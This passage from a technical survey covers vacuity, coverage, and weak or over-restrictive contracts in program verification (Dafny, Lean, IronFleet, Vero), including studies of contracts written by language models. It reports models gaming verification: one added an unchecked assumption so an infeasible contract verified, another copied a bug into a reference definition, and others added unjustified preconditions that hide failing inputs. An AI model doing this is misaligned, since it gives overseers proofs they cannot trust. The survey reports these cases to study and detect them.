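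The natural fix is to let the replacement vary from state to state, so that p may be on in any set of states. With this change, however, two systems with the same behaviour can get different verdicts. A system with a single state that loops back to itself has only one next state, which trivially agrees with itself about p, so the formula holds whether p is on or off and is still vacuous in p. If that state is split into two copies with identical behaviour, and the system can move freely between them, no temporal formula can distinguish the new system from the old one. But p can now be on in one copy and off in the other, which makes the formula fail, so it is no longer vacuous in p.

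Armoni and colleagues noticed in 2003 that irrelevant changes to a system can alter such verdicts. Their trace vacuity, designed for formulas about single executions, lets the value of p differ from one step to the next even when the system returns to the same state. Gurfinkel and Chechik showed that this isn't enough for formulas about branching, and proposed bisimulation vacuity, under which a part of a formula counts as irrelevant only if it is irrelevant in every system with equivalent behaviour. For the single-state loop the approaches compare like this:

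| Requirement on p | Vary p by state | Vary p along the unrolled executions | Vary p in every equivalent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| if p holds now, it holds in every next state | vacuous | not vacuous | not vacuous |
| all next states agree on p | vacuous | vacuous | not vacuous |
| on each path, p either holds next or does not | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous |

The last row is a tautology, and any reasonable definition ought to flag it.

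The stricter definition is harder to check. For the branching-time logic CTL, deciding bisimulation vacuity is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Gurfinkel and Chechik also found large classes of formulas, including those that quantify only over all paths, for which checking vacuous satisfaction is no harder than ordinary model checking. When a subformula occurs once, all the definitions are equivalent to the original one, so the request formula gives the same result under each of them.

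### Coverage changes the system

Vacuity checks alter the formula, while coverage checks alter the system. Chockler and colleagues' 2001 paper starts from a definition of coverage by Hoskote and others. The check starts with a system that satisfies a formula, flips one output signal in one state only, and runs the model checker again on the same formula. If the formula now fails, it covers that state for that signal. If it still holds, the signal's value in that state did not affect the result.

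An uncovered state can mean that the formulas are incomplete and another should be added, or that the system contains something redundant and should be simplified. Coverage makes sense only for signals the system controls. The environment decides the inputs and can produce every combination of them, so an engineer learns nothing from flipping an input in one state.

Katz and others had proposed a stricter standard, under which the formulas are acceptable only if the system behaves equivalently to the most general system they allow. Chockler and colleagues rejected this because a specification should be much more abstract than its implementation. The same objection applies to making the strongest postcondition the goal for contracts.

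In 2003, Chockler and colleagues described a problem with testing whether a formula covers a branch of a design by deleting the branch and checking whether the formula fails. A formula about all executions that held before the deletion still holds afterwards, because fewer executions remain to break it, so the test always reports the branch as uncovered. Their remedy is to alter the system, check whether the formula fails and, if it still holds, check whether it now holds vacuously. They call the first outcome falsity coverage and the second vacuity coverage.

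Their example is a small design that must satisfy G(grant1 → F grant2), which means that whenever the first user gets access, the second user gets access later. Switching off grant2 in one particular state breaks the formula, so falsity coverage counts that state as covered. Switching off grant1 in the state where the first user gets access does not break the formula, but the first user then never gets access, so the formula holds vacuously. The designer evidently had a reason for putting grant1 in that state, and only vacuity coverage detects that it matters there. Vacuity coverage also detects that the absence of grant2 in the initial state matters, because switching it on there would give the second user access again and again, whatever happened to the first.

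### Proving "false" inside a method

Program verifiers took over both ideas in simplified forms. The simplest check adds `assert false` to a method and runs the verifier again.

```
method Middle(lo: int, hi: int) returns (m: int)
  requires 0 < lo < hi <= 1
  ensures lo < m < hi
{
  m := 7;
  assert false;
}
```

An assertion of `false` fails if any allowed execution reaches it. If the verifier proves it, none does, either because the assumptions contradict each other or because the code is dead. Here the proof succeeds because of the precondition. Boogie (the intermediate language into which Dafny translates programs), Why3 and Frama-C offer a version of this check, usually called smoke testing. It tries the assertion at many points in the program.

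Smoke testing is easy to understand but inefficient, because every point needs its own proof attempt. Tomb and Joshi could compare it with their own technique on only one of four collections of Dafny code, because Boogie's implementation failed on many of the others. On that collection, smoke testing took about 11,000 seconds, compared with 8,400 for their technique, and required three and a half times as much solver work. It also produced 2,897 warnings, compared with 78 from their technique. The smoke testing warnings were phrased in terms of the Boogie translation, and there were too many for any developer to sort through.

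### Coverage from the solver's own proof

That technique answers the coverage question without altering the program. When the solver finds that no counterexample exists, it can list the facts it used, called the unsatisfiable core. Tomb and Joshi attach a Boolean label to every assumption and assertion in the program, then check which labels occur in the core.

The encoding is short. In ordinary verification the weakest precondition of `assert P` followed by Q is P ∧ Q, and that of `assume P` is P ⟹ Q. With a label v, these become

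assert P: (v ∧ P) ∧ Q

assume P: (v ⟹ P) ⟹ Q

and the solver receives, as separate named facts, that each label is true. If it leaves out the label of an assumption, v could be false, and then v ⟹ P holds automatically and supplies no information about P. The label of an assumption therefore appears in the core when the proof relies on the assumption. If the solver leaves out the label of an assertion, v could again be false, and the assertion would fail in any execution that reaches it. A proof can omit that label only if no execution does, which means that the assumptions are contradictory at that point.

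An element is uncovered if it has no label in the core. An uncovered goal has a vacuous proof, and an uncovered assumption is unnecessary. An uncovered assignment is code that the contract doesn't constrain or that no execution reaches.

Ordinary Dafny reports two verified items and no errors for the program that calls `Find`. With coverage switched on, it also warns that the false assertion and the check that `i` lies within the list both rest on contradictory assumptions. A second example is a binary search with a precondition that the list is sorted and no postcondition. Dafny still proves that every list access stays within bounds, and reports the precondition as unnecessary because the bounds don't depend on the order. The two `return` statements are uncovered, because any return value would verify. Adding `assert false` would not reveal this weakness, because executions reach the end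 of the method normally.

Tomb and Joshi ran the analysis on two cryptographic libraries from Amazon Web Services, one unpublished project and Dafny's standard library, which together contain 22,792 proof goals. Average time per query rose by between 20% and 73%, depending on the project, but a few very hard queries caused most of the increase. Without the fastest and slowest 1% of queries, the increase was between 3.5% and 9%. The labels also made some previously successful proofs fail, raising the number of failures from 6 to 28. Tomb and Joshi think the method may be hard to use on projects whose proofs already break after small changes.

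Of the 707 warnings, 537 concerned redundant assumptions or redundant assertions, the latter presumably left over from attempts to help the solver. Another 31 came from deliberate proofs by contradiction, for which Dafny now has an annotation that silences the warning, and 17 came from explicit `assume false` statements. The most serious finding was that some of the background axioms Dafny adds to every proof, those about newly allocated objects, were inconsistent. This inconsistency caused 69 warnings in one of the cryptographic libraries, and nobody could have found it by reading that library's contracts. The developers later corrected the axioms.

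The analysis can miss problems. Solvers don't guarantee the smallest possible core, so a label may appear in the core even if the proof doesn't need it. There may also be several cores, so if the assumptions are contradictory but the solver happens to find an ordinary proof of the goal, the goal counts as covered. The analysis can also report an assertion as uncovered when deleting it would break the proof. This happens when the assertion serves only to make the solver use a certain instance of a general fact.

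### Swapping the goal in Lean

In Lean, where people or language models write proofs step by step and Lean checks them, a similar test needs no solver. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, replace the conclusion of a proved theorem with an opaque proposition named VacQ, about which Lean knows nothing, and compile the same proof again. A proof that works toward its conclusion ought to break. If it still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, and the most likely reason is that it derives a contradiction from the hypotheses. A minimal case:

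```
theorem demo (n : Nat) (h : n < n) : n = 7 :=
  absurd h (Nat.lt_irrefl n)
```

The hypothesis `h` is impossible, so `absurd` can prove any goal from it. The same proof works with VacQ in place of `n = 7`.

A much subtler case led Mei and Douglas to build the check. They were translating a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean, and one entry describes the complex zeros of the Fresnel integral, numbered in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed a sequence that lists all the zeros in the first quadrant with strictly increasing real parts. No such sequence exists. The zeros far out lie close to the real axis, and a mirror symmetry maps them to zeros with arbitrarily small real parts, so some zero must have a smaller real part than the first one on the list. Any asymptotic formula therefore follows from these hypotheses. The proof compiled, and all the methods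 in the comparison that relied on a language model or a trained model accepted the statement as a faithful translation, so only the swapped goal exposed the contradiction.

The check performs less well on whole collections of statements. Mei and Douglas ran their vacuity checks on three existing collections of Lean statements and flagged 39 statements. Of these, 13 were already labeled "incorrect", 5 more turned out to be defective, and 21 were false alarms. Two of the collections had no finished proofs available, so Mei and Douglas could apply only a cruder test, which checks whether a one-step proof closes the goal. Many legitimate theorems also have one-step proofs, and Mei and Douglas leave the task of distinguishing them from vacuous statements to future work.

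A program contract in Lean has the same form as these theorems, with the precondition as a hypothesis and the postcondition as the conclusion. The swap would therefore catch a precondition that no input meets, provided the proof uses the contradiction. Otherwise, the proof fails after the swap and the check reports nothing.

### What a clean result leaves open

If the verifier can't prove an `assert false` placed at the end of a method, that is a good sign, but the contract may still be vacuous.

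A reachability test looks only for unreachable code. It can detect a precondition that no input meets, a contradictory axiom or an endless loop, because in each case no execution reaches the end of the method. It can't detect a missing postcondition, an "if" part that never holds or an empty quantifier range, because the method still runs to its end and the contract requires nothing of it there.

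The other is that the solver can miss a contradiction that exists. The contract of `Find`, for example, is false as a statement about all possible arguments, so logically everything follows from it anywhere in the program. But the solver works with particular instances of a general fact, triggered by terms in the code. In a method that calls `Find` on an unknown list with positions far apart, it may find no conflict and fail to prove `false`, even though the axiom is inconsistent. The contradiction among the Fresnel zeros is even harder to find, because deriving it takes nontrivial mathematics about where the zeros lie.

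An input that satisfies a precondition shows that the precondition is not vacuous, and a case in which the "if" part holds does the same for an implication. Such an example is the contract's version of an interesting witness, and a short caller with concrete arguments supplies one. It is worth running the caller as well as verifying it, because a contradictory axiom can let the verifier accept an impossible call but does not change what the compiled program does.

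A contract can pass all of these tests and still be weak. For example, the sort contract requires only ascending order, which an array full of zeros also meets. Its precondition allows every array, and there are no axioms to conflict. The swap inside the loop is covered because replacing it with some other assignment would leave the array out of order. Under Tomb and Joshi's definition, an element is covered if at least one change to it could make verification fail, even if other changes might not.

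## Weak contracts that let buggy programs through

Weak contracts, such as one that requires only that a sort's output be in ascending order, are harder to notice than vacuous ones. Every clause is true of the intended program and relevant to the task, but a necessary clause is missing.

### An implication where an equivalence was needed

The GPT-4 contract for the elements common to two arrays shows how small the slip can be. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, pair it with a working program and then break the program. With shorter names, and with Dafny's membership test `in` instead of a helper predicate, the pair reads:

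```
method Common(a: array<int>, b: array<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall v :: v in r ==> v in a[..] && v in b[..]
  ensures forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < |r| ==> r[p] != r[q]
{
  r := [];
  for n := 0 to a.Length
    invariant forall v :: v in r ==> v in a[..] && v in b[..]
    invariant forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < |r| ==> r[p] != r[q]
  {
    if a[n] in b[..] && a[n] !in r {
      r := r + [a[n]];
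    }
  }
}
```

The loop goes through `a` and appends each element that also occurs in `b`, unless the result already contains it. Dafny proves that this code meets the contract. Amaral and colleagues then delete the `if` block, as a careless programmer might. The method now returns an empty list for any two arrays, yet Dafny still verifies it.

Both `ensures` clauses restrict only the elements that are in the result, so an empty list satisfies them. It satisfies both loop invariants for the same reason. Tomb and Joshi's coverage analysis would probably not expose this weakness, because appending an arbitrary number could break the first clause even though appending nothing does not.

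The repair changes one arrow in the contract:

```
  ensures forall v :: v in r <==> v in a[..] && v in b[..]
```

The original code is still right, but the verifier now rejects it. All the verifier knows about a loop is what the invariants state, and these two don't require anything to be in the result. The loop needs a third:

```
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < n && a[k] in b[..] ==> a[k] in r
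```

After n passes, the invariant requires the result to contain every one of the first n elements of `a` that occurs in `b`. When the loop ends, n equals the length of `a`, so the result must contain every number that occurs in both arrays, which the old implication did not require. The program without the `if` block now fails. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the element at position 1 is 4, so after that pass the invariant requires a 4 in the result, but the list is empty.

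Strengthening a contract in this way makes the proof of correct code fail until someone works out the invariant, and putting the old arrow back is quicker. Reading the contract may not reveal the weakness either. Lahiri notes that the people who labelled this one by hand had marked it as strong. Amaral and colleagues found the same one-way arrow in two more contracts from the same collection, one for another common-elements task and one for finding the elements of one array that are missing from a second. Both contracts accept an empty list.

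### Common gaps

A few omissions are common in weak contracts. In the table, `a` is the input array, `r` is a returned list or array, and `m` is a returned number.

| Gap | What the method should do | What the postcondition requires | A wrong program that meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| one direction of an equivalence | list the even numbers in `a` | `forall x :: x in r ==> x in a[..] && x % 2 == 0` | returns an empty list |
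| length without content | return a reversed copy of `a` | `r.Length == a.Length` | returns zeros |
| content without order | return a reversed copy of `a` | `multiset(r[..]) == multiset(a[..])` | returns an unchanged copy |
| bounds without a value | return the smallest element of `a` | `forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> m <= a[i]` | returns a number below every element |
| nothing about what must stay unchanged | write `v` at position `p` of `a` | `a[p] == v` | writes `v` at every position |

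Some published contracts bound the result without fixing its value. Lahiri found one for the largest difference between any two elements of a list. It requires only that the result be an upper bound on these differences, so a program that always returns one more than the right answer would meet it, yet human labellers had marked it as strong. Silva and colleagues describe a method that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its contract requires a result of at least zero, so a body that always returns 0 verifies. Amaral and colleagues examined a contract for the sum of the common divisors of two numbers. The contract only compares the sum with each divisor separately. The common divisors of 12 and 18 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 12, but the contract would also accept 7, the sum a program gets if it skips 2 and 3.

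When a method selects elements from an array, it is easy to forget to specify the order of the output in the contract. *VeriEquivBench* (2025), a benchmark of verifiable code, reprints a Dafny contract that doesn't require the selected elements to stay in their original relative order.

In Dafny, the line `modifies a` lets a method change any element of the array `a`, so the contract must also say which elements stay the same. Norvell's course notes, *Dafny. Slide set 020 Arrays* (2020), give the specification of a method that compares two elements and may swap them. One clause requires the two final values to be the initial ones, in the same or the opposite order. Another requires every other element to keep its old value, because otherwise the method could overwrite the rest of the array.

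Amaral and colleagues found a contract for inserting a value into a binary search tree, which keeps values in sorted order. The contract requires the output to be a valid search tree but doesn't require it to contain the new value, so a program that returns the tree unchanged would satisfy it.

Sometimes each clause of a contract is sound, but together they miss a case. *VeriEquivBench* reprints a contract for finding a value in a sorted array. It requires that if the returned index lies within the array, the value is at that index, and if the index is −1, the value is not in the array. A program that always returns −2 meets both conditions without reading the array.

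### Faults in the specifications of real systems

Textbook methods are small enough to check by eye. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used code review and testing to examine three much larger verified programs, each with between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. IronFleet is written in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar are written in the proof assistant Coq. Each program coordinates several servers that keep copies of the same data.

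The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk; three were in the verification tools; and two were in the specifications. Neither specification bug made a running server misbehave, but each would have let a faulty program pass verification. The researchers also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none, whereas one year of bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs.

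The fault in Chapar was in a test program for clients. One client stores a photo and then a post saying that the photo is there, and any client that sees the post should also see the photo. The assertion was meant to check the photo, but it checked that the post was not empty. The program reaches the assertion only when the post reads "Uploaded", so the assertion could never fail.

IronFleet's gap was more serious. A client's request can reach a server twice, because networks duplicate packets and clients resend requests that appear lost. Replication libraries usually number each client's requests and skip the repeats. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed only seven lines to build a server that no longer skipped repeats and still passed verification.

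They also demonstrated the gap without touching the server's code. They combined the server's specification with that of a small counter application included in IronFleet, and proved in Dafny that, under the combined specification, a single counting operation could leave the counter at any value.

A third approach used a tool that disables random pieces of Dafny code and reruns the verifier. The researchers ran it separately on three functions they had chosen, and it took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to find a change that removed the filter and still verified. The search is slow partly because IronFleet describes the server both as a protocol and as an implementation, and a change has to match in both.

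IronFleet's developers confirmed the finding but did not accept that it was a bug. They already knew that the specification didn't cover repeated requests, and their understanding of linearizability, the guarantee they had proved, did not include handling them. They said the application running on top could filter out repeats itself, and they added a comment to the source code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug, because applications generally expect such a library to handle repeats.

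Two faults in three research prototypes are too few to estimate a rate. Silva and colleagues mention later cases, including ten specification bugs that the tool IronSpec found in six verified Dafny systems, and a gap in the verified C compiler CompCert, whose model of the PowerPC processor didn't limit the width of a number embedded in an instruction. Such faults often do no visible harm because, as Fonseca and colleagues explain, a verified component misbehaves only if the code has a bug and the specification or the verifier has a matching one. In IronFleet the programmers had written the filter anyway, so the missing clause did not matter until somebody removed the filter.

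### When a weak contract is the right one

IronFleet's developers relied on the sound principle that a contract may leave open anything it isn't meant to guarantee. Some proofs cover only safety, meaning that the program never does certain bad things, such as reading outside an array. One such proof, which took five months, shows that a C program of more than 1,000 lines is free of runtime errors. The program reads X.509 certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. Since it handles files from strangers, the proof is worth having even if it doesn't establish that the program interprets every certificate correctly.

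A contract can also leave a choice to later programmers. Toccata's *Removing duplicate elements in an array, using a mutable set*, an example for the Why3 verifier, requires the result to contain each value from the input exactly once and no other values, in any order. One programmer could keep the first copy of each value, and another could sort the array and drop neighbouring repeats. This is the "content without order" gap in the table, though nobody needs the order here.

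The strongest technical case comes from regression verification, which proves that a changed program still does what its callers rely on. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, use a C function that shrinks a box by a fixed margin. The old version reduces the width by 2 but forgets the height, and the new version reduces both. One caller, `usable_width`, uses only the width. Comparing the two versions in full reports a difference, which is the bug fix itself. The researchers instead summarise the old version with a contract whose only postcondition is

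```
ensures o->w == b->w - 2;
```

where `b` is the original box and `o` the new one. The contract lets the function change the height but doesn't require any particular value for it.

Their proof that this is enough has two conditions:

- The contract accepts every output that the old version can produce.
- For every input on which the old version ran safely, every output that the contract accepts agrees with the new version's output on the part that the caller uses.

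The contract accepts the old version's actual output, so by the second condition that output agrees with the new version's where it matters. This argument assumes that both versions terminate. The contract must specify the width exactly, but its constraint on the height can be arbitrarily loose. If the contract required only that the new width be smaller than the old, it would accept widths that the old version never produces, and the check would raise a false alarm, though it would still not miss a real change.

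On 272 pairs of C programs, the tool reached 70 verdicts without contracts and 105 with contracts written by Claude Opus 4.8. Of the 35 additional verdicts, 9 correctly identified a difference and 26 counted as false alarms.

Charalambous and colleagues also asked whether language models could have written stronger contracts. They had three models write partial contracts for small C programs and then try for up to five rounds to strengthen them. Where the contracts could be compared, the final one was usually equivalent to the first (18 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.8, 13 of 15 for Kimi K2.6 and 14 of 18 for Qwen3.6-27B). They conclude that stopping early loses almost nothing. The evidence is limited because the programs average about 20 lines, the models could strengthen a contract only within its original form, and the tool could not rank the two contracts in about 40% of comparisons. A contract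 that a model fails to strengthen may also be far from what the user wanted.

### Deliberate freedom or omission

You can't tell from the contract alone whether a gap is deliberate. A useful test is whether the author would accept every program that the contract admits. The common-elements contract fails this test, because nobody who asks for the common elements wants a program that always returns an empty list. Toccata's contract passes as long as the callers don't care about order.

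Nobody can check every program a contract admits, but a good start is to see whether it accepts programs that return an empty list, a constant or the unchanged input. This would expose most of the gaps described above. A contract that rejects these programs can still accept more elaborate buggy ones. To find IronFleet's gap, for example, somebody had to think of the one feature to remove.

Whether a contract is too weak also depends on what it is for. The partial contract for the box-shrinking function allows any height, but Charalambous and colleagues use it only to summarise existing code for a proof about one caller, which doesn't use the height. The contract would be too weak if a programmer later took it as the requirement for a replacement, or added a caller that used the height.

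IronFleet shows that developers and users may disagree about whether a specification is strong enough. Its developers were content to let the application handle repeats, but an application programmer who expected the library to do so would have learned otherwise from wrong results. The developers added a comment stating which guarantee users have to supply themselves, though this doesn't strengthen the specification.

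### What practitioners report about model-written specifications

In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, formal methods consultant Hillel Wayne (2026) describes specifications that beginners produce with language models. His examples are in TLA+ and Alloy, two languages for describing a system's design so that a tool can check its properties. He reports that 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude".

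One project's Alloy file defines a data snapshot import as allowed if the policy permits unsigned imports or the snapshot is signed. The file includes checks for two properties: an unsigned snapshot can't be imported when the policy forbids unsigned imports, and a signed snapshot can always be imported. Both follow directly from the definition, so at most they check that the author wrote it down correctly. The Chapar assertion had the same defect, and people wrote it years before such models existed. Wayne also noticed that the Alloy file doesn't compile, so nobody had run even these checks.

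The project's TLA+ file is similar. One step both records that an attack has been detected and sets the decision to "block". The property to check is that detection implies blocking. Wayne calls such properties obvious. They can catch a forgotten update and help an author get oriented, but in his view the value of formal methods lies in subtle properties, which fail because of concurrency or events several steps apart. He says he sees this problem in almost every specification written by AI.

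Wayne also gives a counterexample. Cheng Huang, an engineer, used a model to write a specification with a much richer property, which requires that a read never return an older version of a piece of data than any version committed before the read. Wayne suggests two explanations: the system already had a complete specification in another language, and Huang is an expert who could ask for more. Expertise didn't always help, though, as Wayne and a client recently failed to get Claude to write a good liveness property, which requires that something eventually happen.

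These are one consultant's observations from March 2026, and he warned that they might be obsolete by June. The measurements of program contracts by Qian and colleagues are consistent with them. Wayne's larger doubt is how much models help beginners. He writes that a model would be a real help if it cut the practice a beginner needs from 80 hours to 20, but that it might cut the time only to 75.

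## Over-restrictive contracts that reject correct programs

A contract can also fail in the opposite direction, by ruling out programs or inputs that its author meant to allow. Suppose a method has to look for a number in a sorted array and return any position where it occurs, or −1 if it doesn't occur. This contract matches the task:

```
method Search(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (r: int)
  requires isSorted(a[..])
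  ensures r == -1 ==> key !in a[..]
  ensures r != -1 ==> 0 <= r < a.Length && a[r] == key
```

Each change in the table makes the contract over-restrictive, but the verifier doesn't respond to them in the same way.

| Fault | Change to the contract | What it wrongly excludes | Proof for a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| infeasible | the postcondition becomes `0 <= r < a.Length && a[r] == key` | every program | fails |
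| fitted to one program | the postcondition gains `forall k :: 0 <= k < r ==> a[k] != key` | programs that return a later copy of the number | succeeds if the program returns the first copy |
| precondition too strong | the precondition becomes `forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] < a[j]` | arrays with repeated numbers | succeeds |

### Contracts that no program can meet

*Verus-SpecGym* gives the example of the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number 24. The right answer is −1, but the infeasible contract requires a position that holds 24. A proof has to cover every allowed input, so one input like this makes every proof fail.

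Failing to prove that a contract accepts a correct input-output pair doesn't show that the contract is at fault, because the proof can also fail when the contract is fine. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked language models for such proofs. Experts had written and cross-checked the 164 contracts, but the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, completed the proofs for every pair on only 50 of them.

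Infeasibility often comes from an input the author didn't think of. Yang and colleagues show a contract for returning the first of the longest strings in a list, whose tie-breaking clause contradicts itself when the list contains duplicates. In Dafny, a clause with this defect might look like this, where `s` is the list and `r` the result:

```
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < |s| && 0 <= j < |s|
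    && s[i] == r && |s[j]| == |r| ==> i <= j
```

The clause is meant to ensure that the result comes before every other string of the same length. For the list "no", "no", the only possible result is "no", which occurs at positions 0 and 1. With i = 1 and j = 0, the clause requires 1 ≤ 0, which is false.

A contract with precondition P and postcondition Q is infeasible exactly when

∃x: P(x) ∧ ∀y: ¬Q(x, y),

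that is, when some allowed input has no acceptable output. Anyone who proves this formula shows that the contract is at fault, whatever the code looks like. *WybeCoder* (2026), a system in which language models write and verify programs in Lean, lets the models prove the formula for a VERINA task instead of verifying a program. Nobody tells them which contracts are feasible. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus each proved 12 contracts infeasible, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet proved 11. Harmonic, an AI company, had earlier proved that 23 of VERINA's reference implementations violate their contracts, but that is a weaker finding, because the program could be the one at fault.

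An infeasible contract blocks every proof that doesn't rely on unchecked assumptions. In a transcript from *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, a model recognized that no output could satisfy the contract and then added an unchecked assumption, after which the verifier accepted every obligation. The verifier also reports no error if the method has no body to check, as with the contradictory `Find` axiom.

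### Vero's audit

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, turned such proofs into a way of correcting a benchmark. Vero consists of 43 Lean projects translated from real Python, Dafny, Verus and Coq repositories, with 2,705 specifications in all. An agent has to prove that the functions of a project meet them. Each specification is a statement about an arbitrary implementation, so an agent can also state, and try to prove, that no implementation satisfies it. The audit accepts a machine-checked proof of any of these claims:

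- the reference implementation violates at least one specification;
- no implementation can meet a particular specification;
- no implementation can meet a particular group of specifications together, although each can be met alone.

Ye and colleagues ran the audit while building the benchmark and checked every finding by hand. They found 38 defective specifications in 9 of the 43 projects, as well as six groups of specifications that contradict themselves. Mistranslated definitions caused 18 of the defects, 16 of them in a single project on Huffman coding, so the 38 defects are not all independent. Another 17 specifications lacked a condition on the inputs, two didn't match the reference implementation, and one directly conflicted with another specification.

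Two specifications of a Base64 function contradicted each other. Base64 writes binary data as text and uses the character = as padding. One specification required the function to recognise = as padding, while the other required it to reject every character whose code lies between those of 9 and A, which includes =. Both had passed manual review and Lean's type checker, but an agent proved the contradiction in almost a single line. The repair excluded = from the rejected range.

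In a project on bitmasks, which are rows of bits that a program combines position by position, three specifications required the result to have as many bits as the first mask, without limiting the inputs to masks of equal length. The reference implementation stops at the end of the shorter mask, so combining a three-bit mask with a two-bit mask gives two bits instead of the required three. An implementation that padded the shorter mask might have met the specifications, so the proof shows only that the program and its specification conflict, and a person has to decide which to change. Related specifications already required masks of equal length, and the researchers added the same condition here.

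Four other bitmask specifications failed on very long masks, and the second of the two agents running the audit found that the first attempt to repair them was unsound. The researchers then proved that the reference implementation satisfies all seven repaired specifications. Using two agents helped only a little in finding defects. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 and OpenAI's Codex found 30, with 25 in common.

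Ye and colleagues point out that the audit shows only that specifications can be satisfied, not that they describe the intended behavior. It would miss the other two faults in the table, because a reference implementation can satisfy a postcondition written to fit it, and a stricter precondition makes the postcondition easier to satisfy.

### Postconditions fitted to one program

The extra clause in the search contract comes from *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026), in which language models wrote contracts and proof hints for 110 Dafny programs, each supplied with a description and tests. One program searches an array from front to back, and its description asks for an index where the value occurs, or −1. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 added a clause requiring that the value not occur before the returned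 index.

The clause is true of this program, and the loop invariant already contains the fact that proves it, so the verifier accepts the contract. A search from back to front also fits the description, but the contract would reject it. The fault stays hidden as long as the contract is tried only on the program the model wrote it from.

Ordinary tests don't reveal an over-restrictive postcondition either. When searching the array 3, 2, 1, 3 for the value 3, the test asserts that the result is 0 or 3. Dafny has to prove this from the contract, and a stronger contract makes that easier. Faria and colleagues therefore added assertions that should fail, such as that the result is 0. Dafny can't prove this from the correct contract, so if it succeeds after a clause is added, that clause wrongly rules out 3.

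In a comparison with expert versions, 106 of the 110 programs' contracts were equivalent, one had a postcondition that was too strong, and three had preconditions weaker than the description. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four contracts after receiving the results of the tests that should have failed. But whoever writes such a test has to know which choices the task leaves open.

A contract fitted to a faulty program accepts the bug and rejects the fix. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined contracts that three models wrote from a requirement and a faulty program. Among the contracts under which the verifier would accept the faulty program, more than half for each model had followed the faulty code instead of merely being too weak. The share was 81.82% for GPT-5.5, but that figure is less certain because 41.68% of the model's syntactically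 correct contracts were classed as inconclusive.

*Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example of a contract that copied a bug. Lahiri's pipeline uses GPT-5.6 Sol to translate a Python program and its postcondition into Dafny and prove that the program meets the postcondition. The data are 103 correct Python programs, each paired with a buggy one. The model must define the library functions and the precondition before it sees the postcondition, so it can't choose them to suit the proof. The pipeline produced 77 proofs, 72 for correct programs and 5 for buggy ones.

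One of the buggy programs returns the largest element of a list plus 1. The postcondition requires the result to equal Python's `max`, which should have exposed the bug. But when the model defined `max` in Dafny, it copied the buggy program's loop, including the extra 1. For a list containing only 5, the program and the definition both give 6, so the contract would reject a correct program that returned 5.

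### Preconditions that exclude legitimate inputs

A stricter precondition never breaks an existing proof and can make a failed one succeed, but it weakens the contract as a whole. For example, the search contract that requires strictly increasing elements doesn't cover the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, so the program may return anything for it.

Three of the other four buggy programs in Lahiri's experiment passed in this way. One of them reads groups of nested parentheses separated by spaces. From the description, the model inferred preconditions that the text is not empty and has no space at the start, no space at the end and no double spaces. These preconditions exclude exactly the inputs on which the program fails. The other two programs fail on lists with fractional numbers, which were excluded because the model had translated the Python list as a Dafny sequence of integers. A type can act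 as a precondition, and it is easy to miss because it has no `requires` line.

The fifth buggy program, which sorts an array, fails only on negative numbers. The model excluded these as well, but here the description does ask for non-negative integers, so the exclusion was right. Lahiri blames the dataset's label, which depended on a test with a negative number.

The same experiment shows that a missing precondition can make a contract reject a correct program. The pipeline also tried to prove that programs violate their postconditions, and it found counterexamples for six of the correct programs. All six are real, on inputs that the descriptions don't exclude. One program combines two strings of zeros and ones, and its postcondition requires the result to be as long as each of them. No result can satisfy this for the strings 10 and 1, so the contract is infeasible until a precondition requires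 equal lengths. Another program computes a power of 2 modulo p, and its postcondition requires the result to be at least 0 and less than p, which is impossible if p is negative.

Ten of the eleven verdicts that contradicted the dataset's labels depended on a precondition. The problem was worse without the pipeline's restrictions. When the model could write the contract, program and proof together, it proved 98% of the buggy programs, and 56% of those proofs contained an unjustified precondition.

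A verified caller can expose an over-restrictive precondition, just as it can an impossible one. For example, a caller that passes an array with repeated numbers to the strict search will get an error. Users who call a program's outermost method directly get no such warning. Vacuity checks don't help much. The tool of Silva and colleagues rejects a proof of strength if Dafny detects that the precondition allows no input, but it doesn't catch a precondition that merely allows too few. A single score for the whole contract also gives little guidance. On the measure that Misu and colleagues examine, the case-swapping contract scores 0.36 and an exact postcondition 0.94, but the gap doesn't show that the precondition is part of the problem.

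### Comparing generated contracts with VERINA's references

We can measure how often language models write over-restrictive contracts by comparing their contracts with trusted ones. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kafle and colleagues, 2026) did this for LeetProof, a system that turns a task description into a contract, a program and a proof. LeetProof uses a verifier inside Lean that combines random testing, an automatic solver and step-by-step proofs.

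A language model drafts the contract together with about ten test cases, each with an input and its expected output, and a model acting as judge reviews the draft. The system then applies property-based testing, which generates many random values in search of a counterexample. For each test case, it checks that the precondition accepts the input, that the postcondition accepts the expected output, and that the postcondition rejects every other output it tries. These other outputs are either random or small alterations of the expected one.

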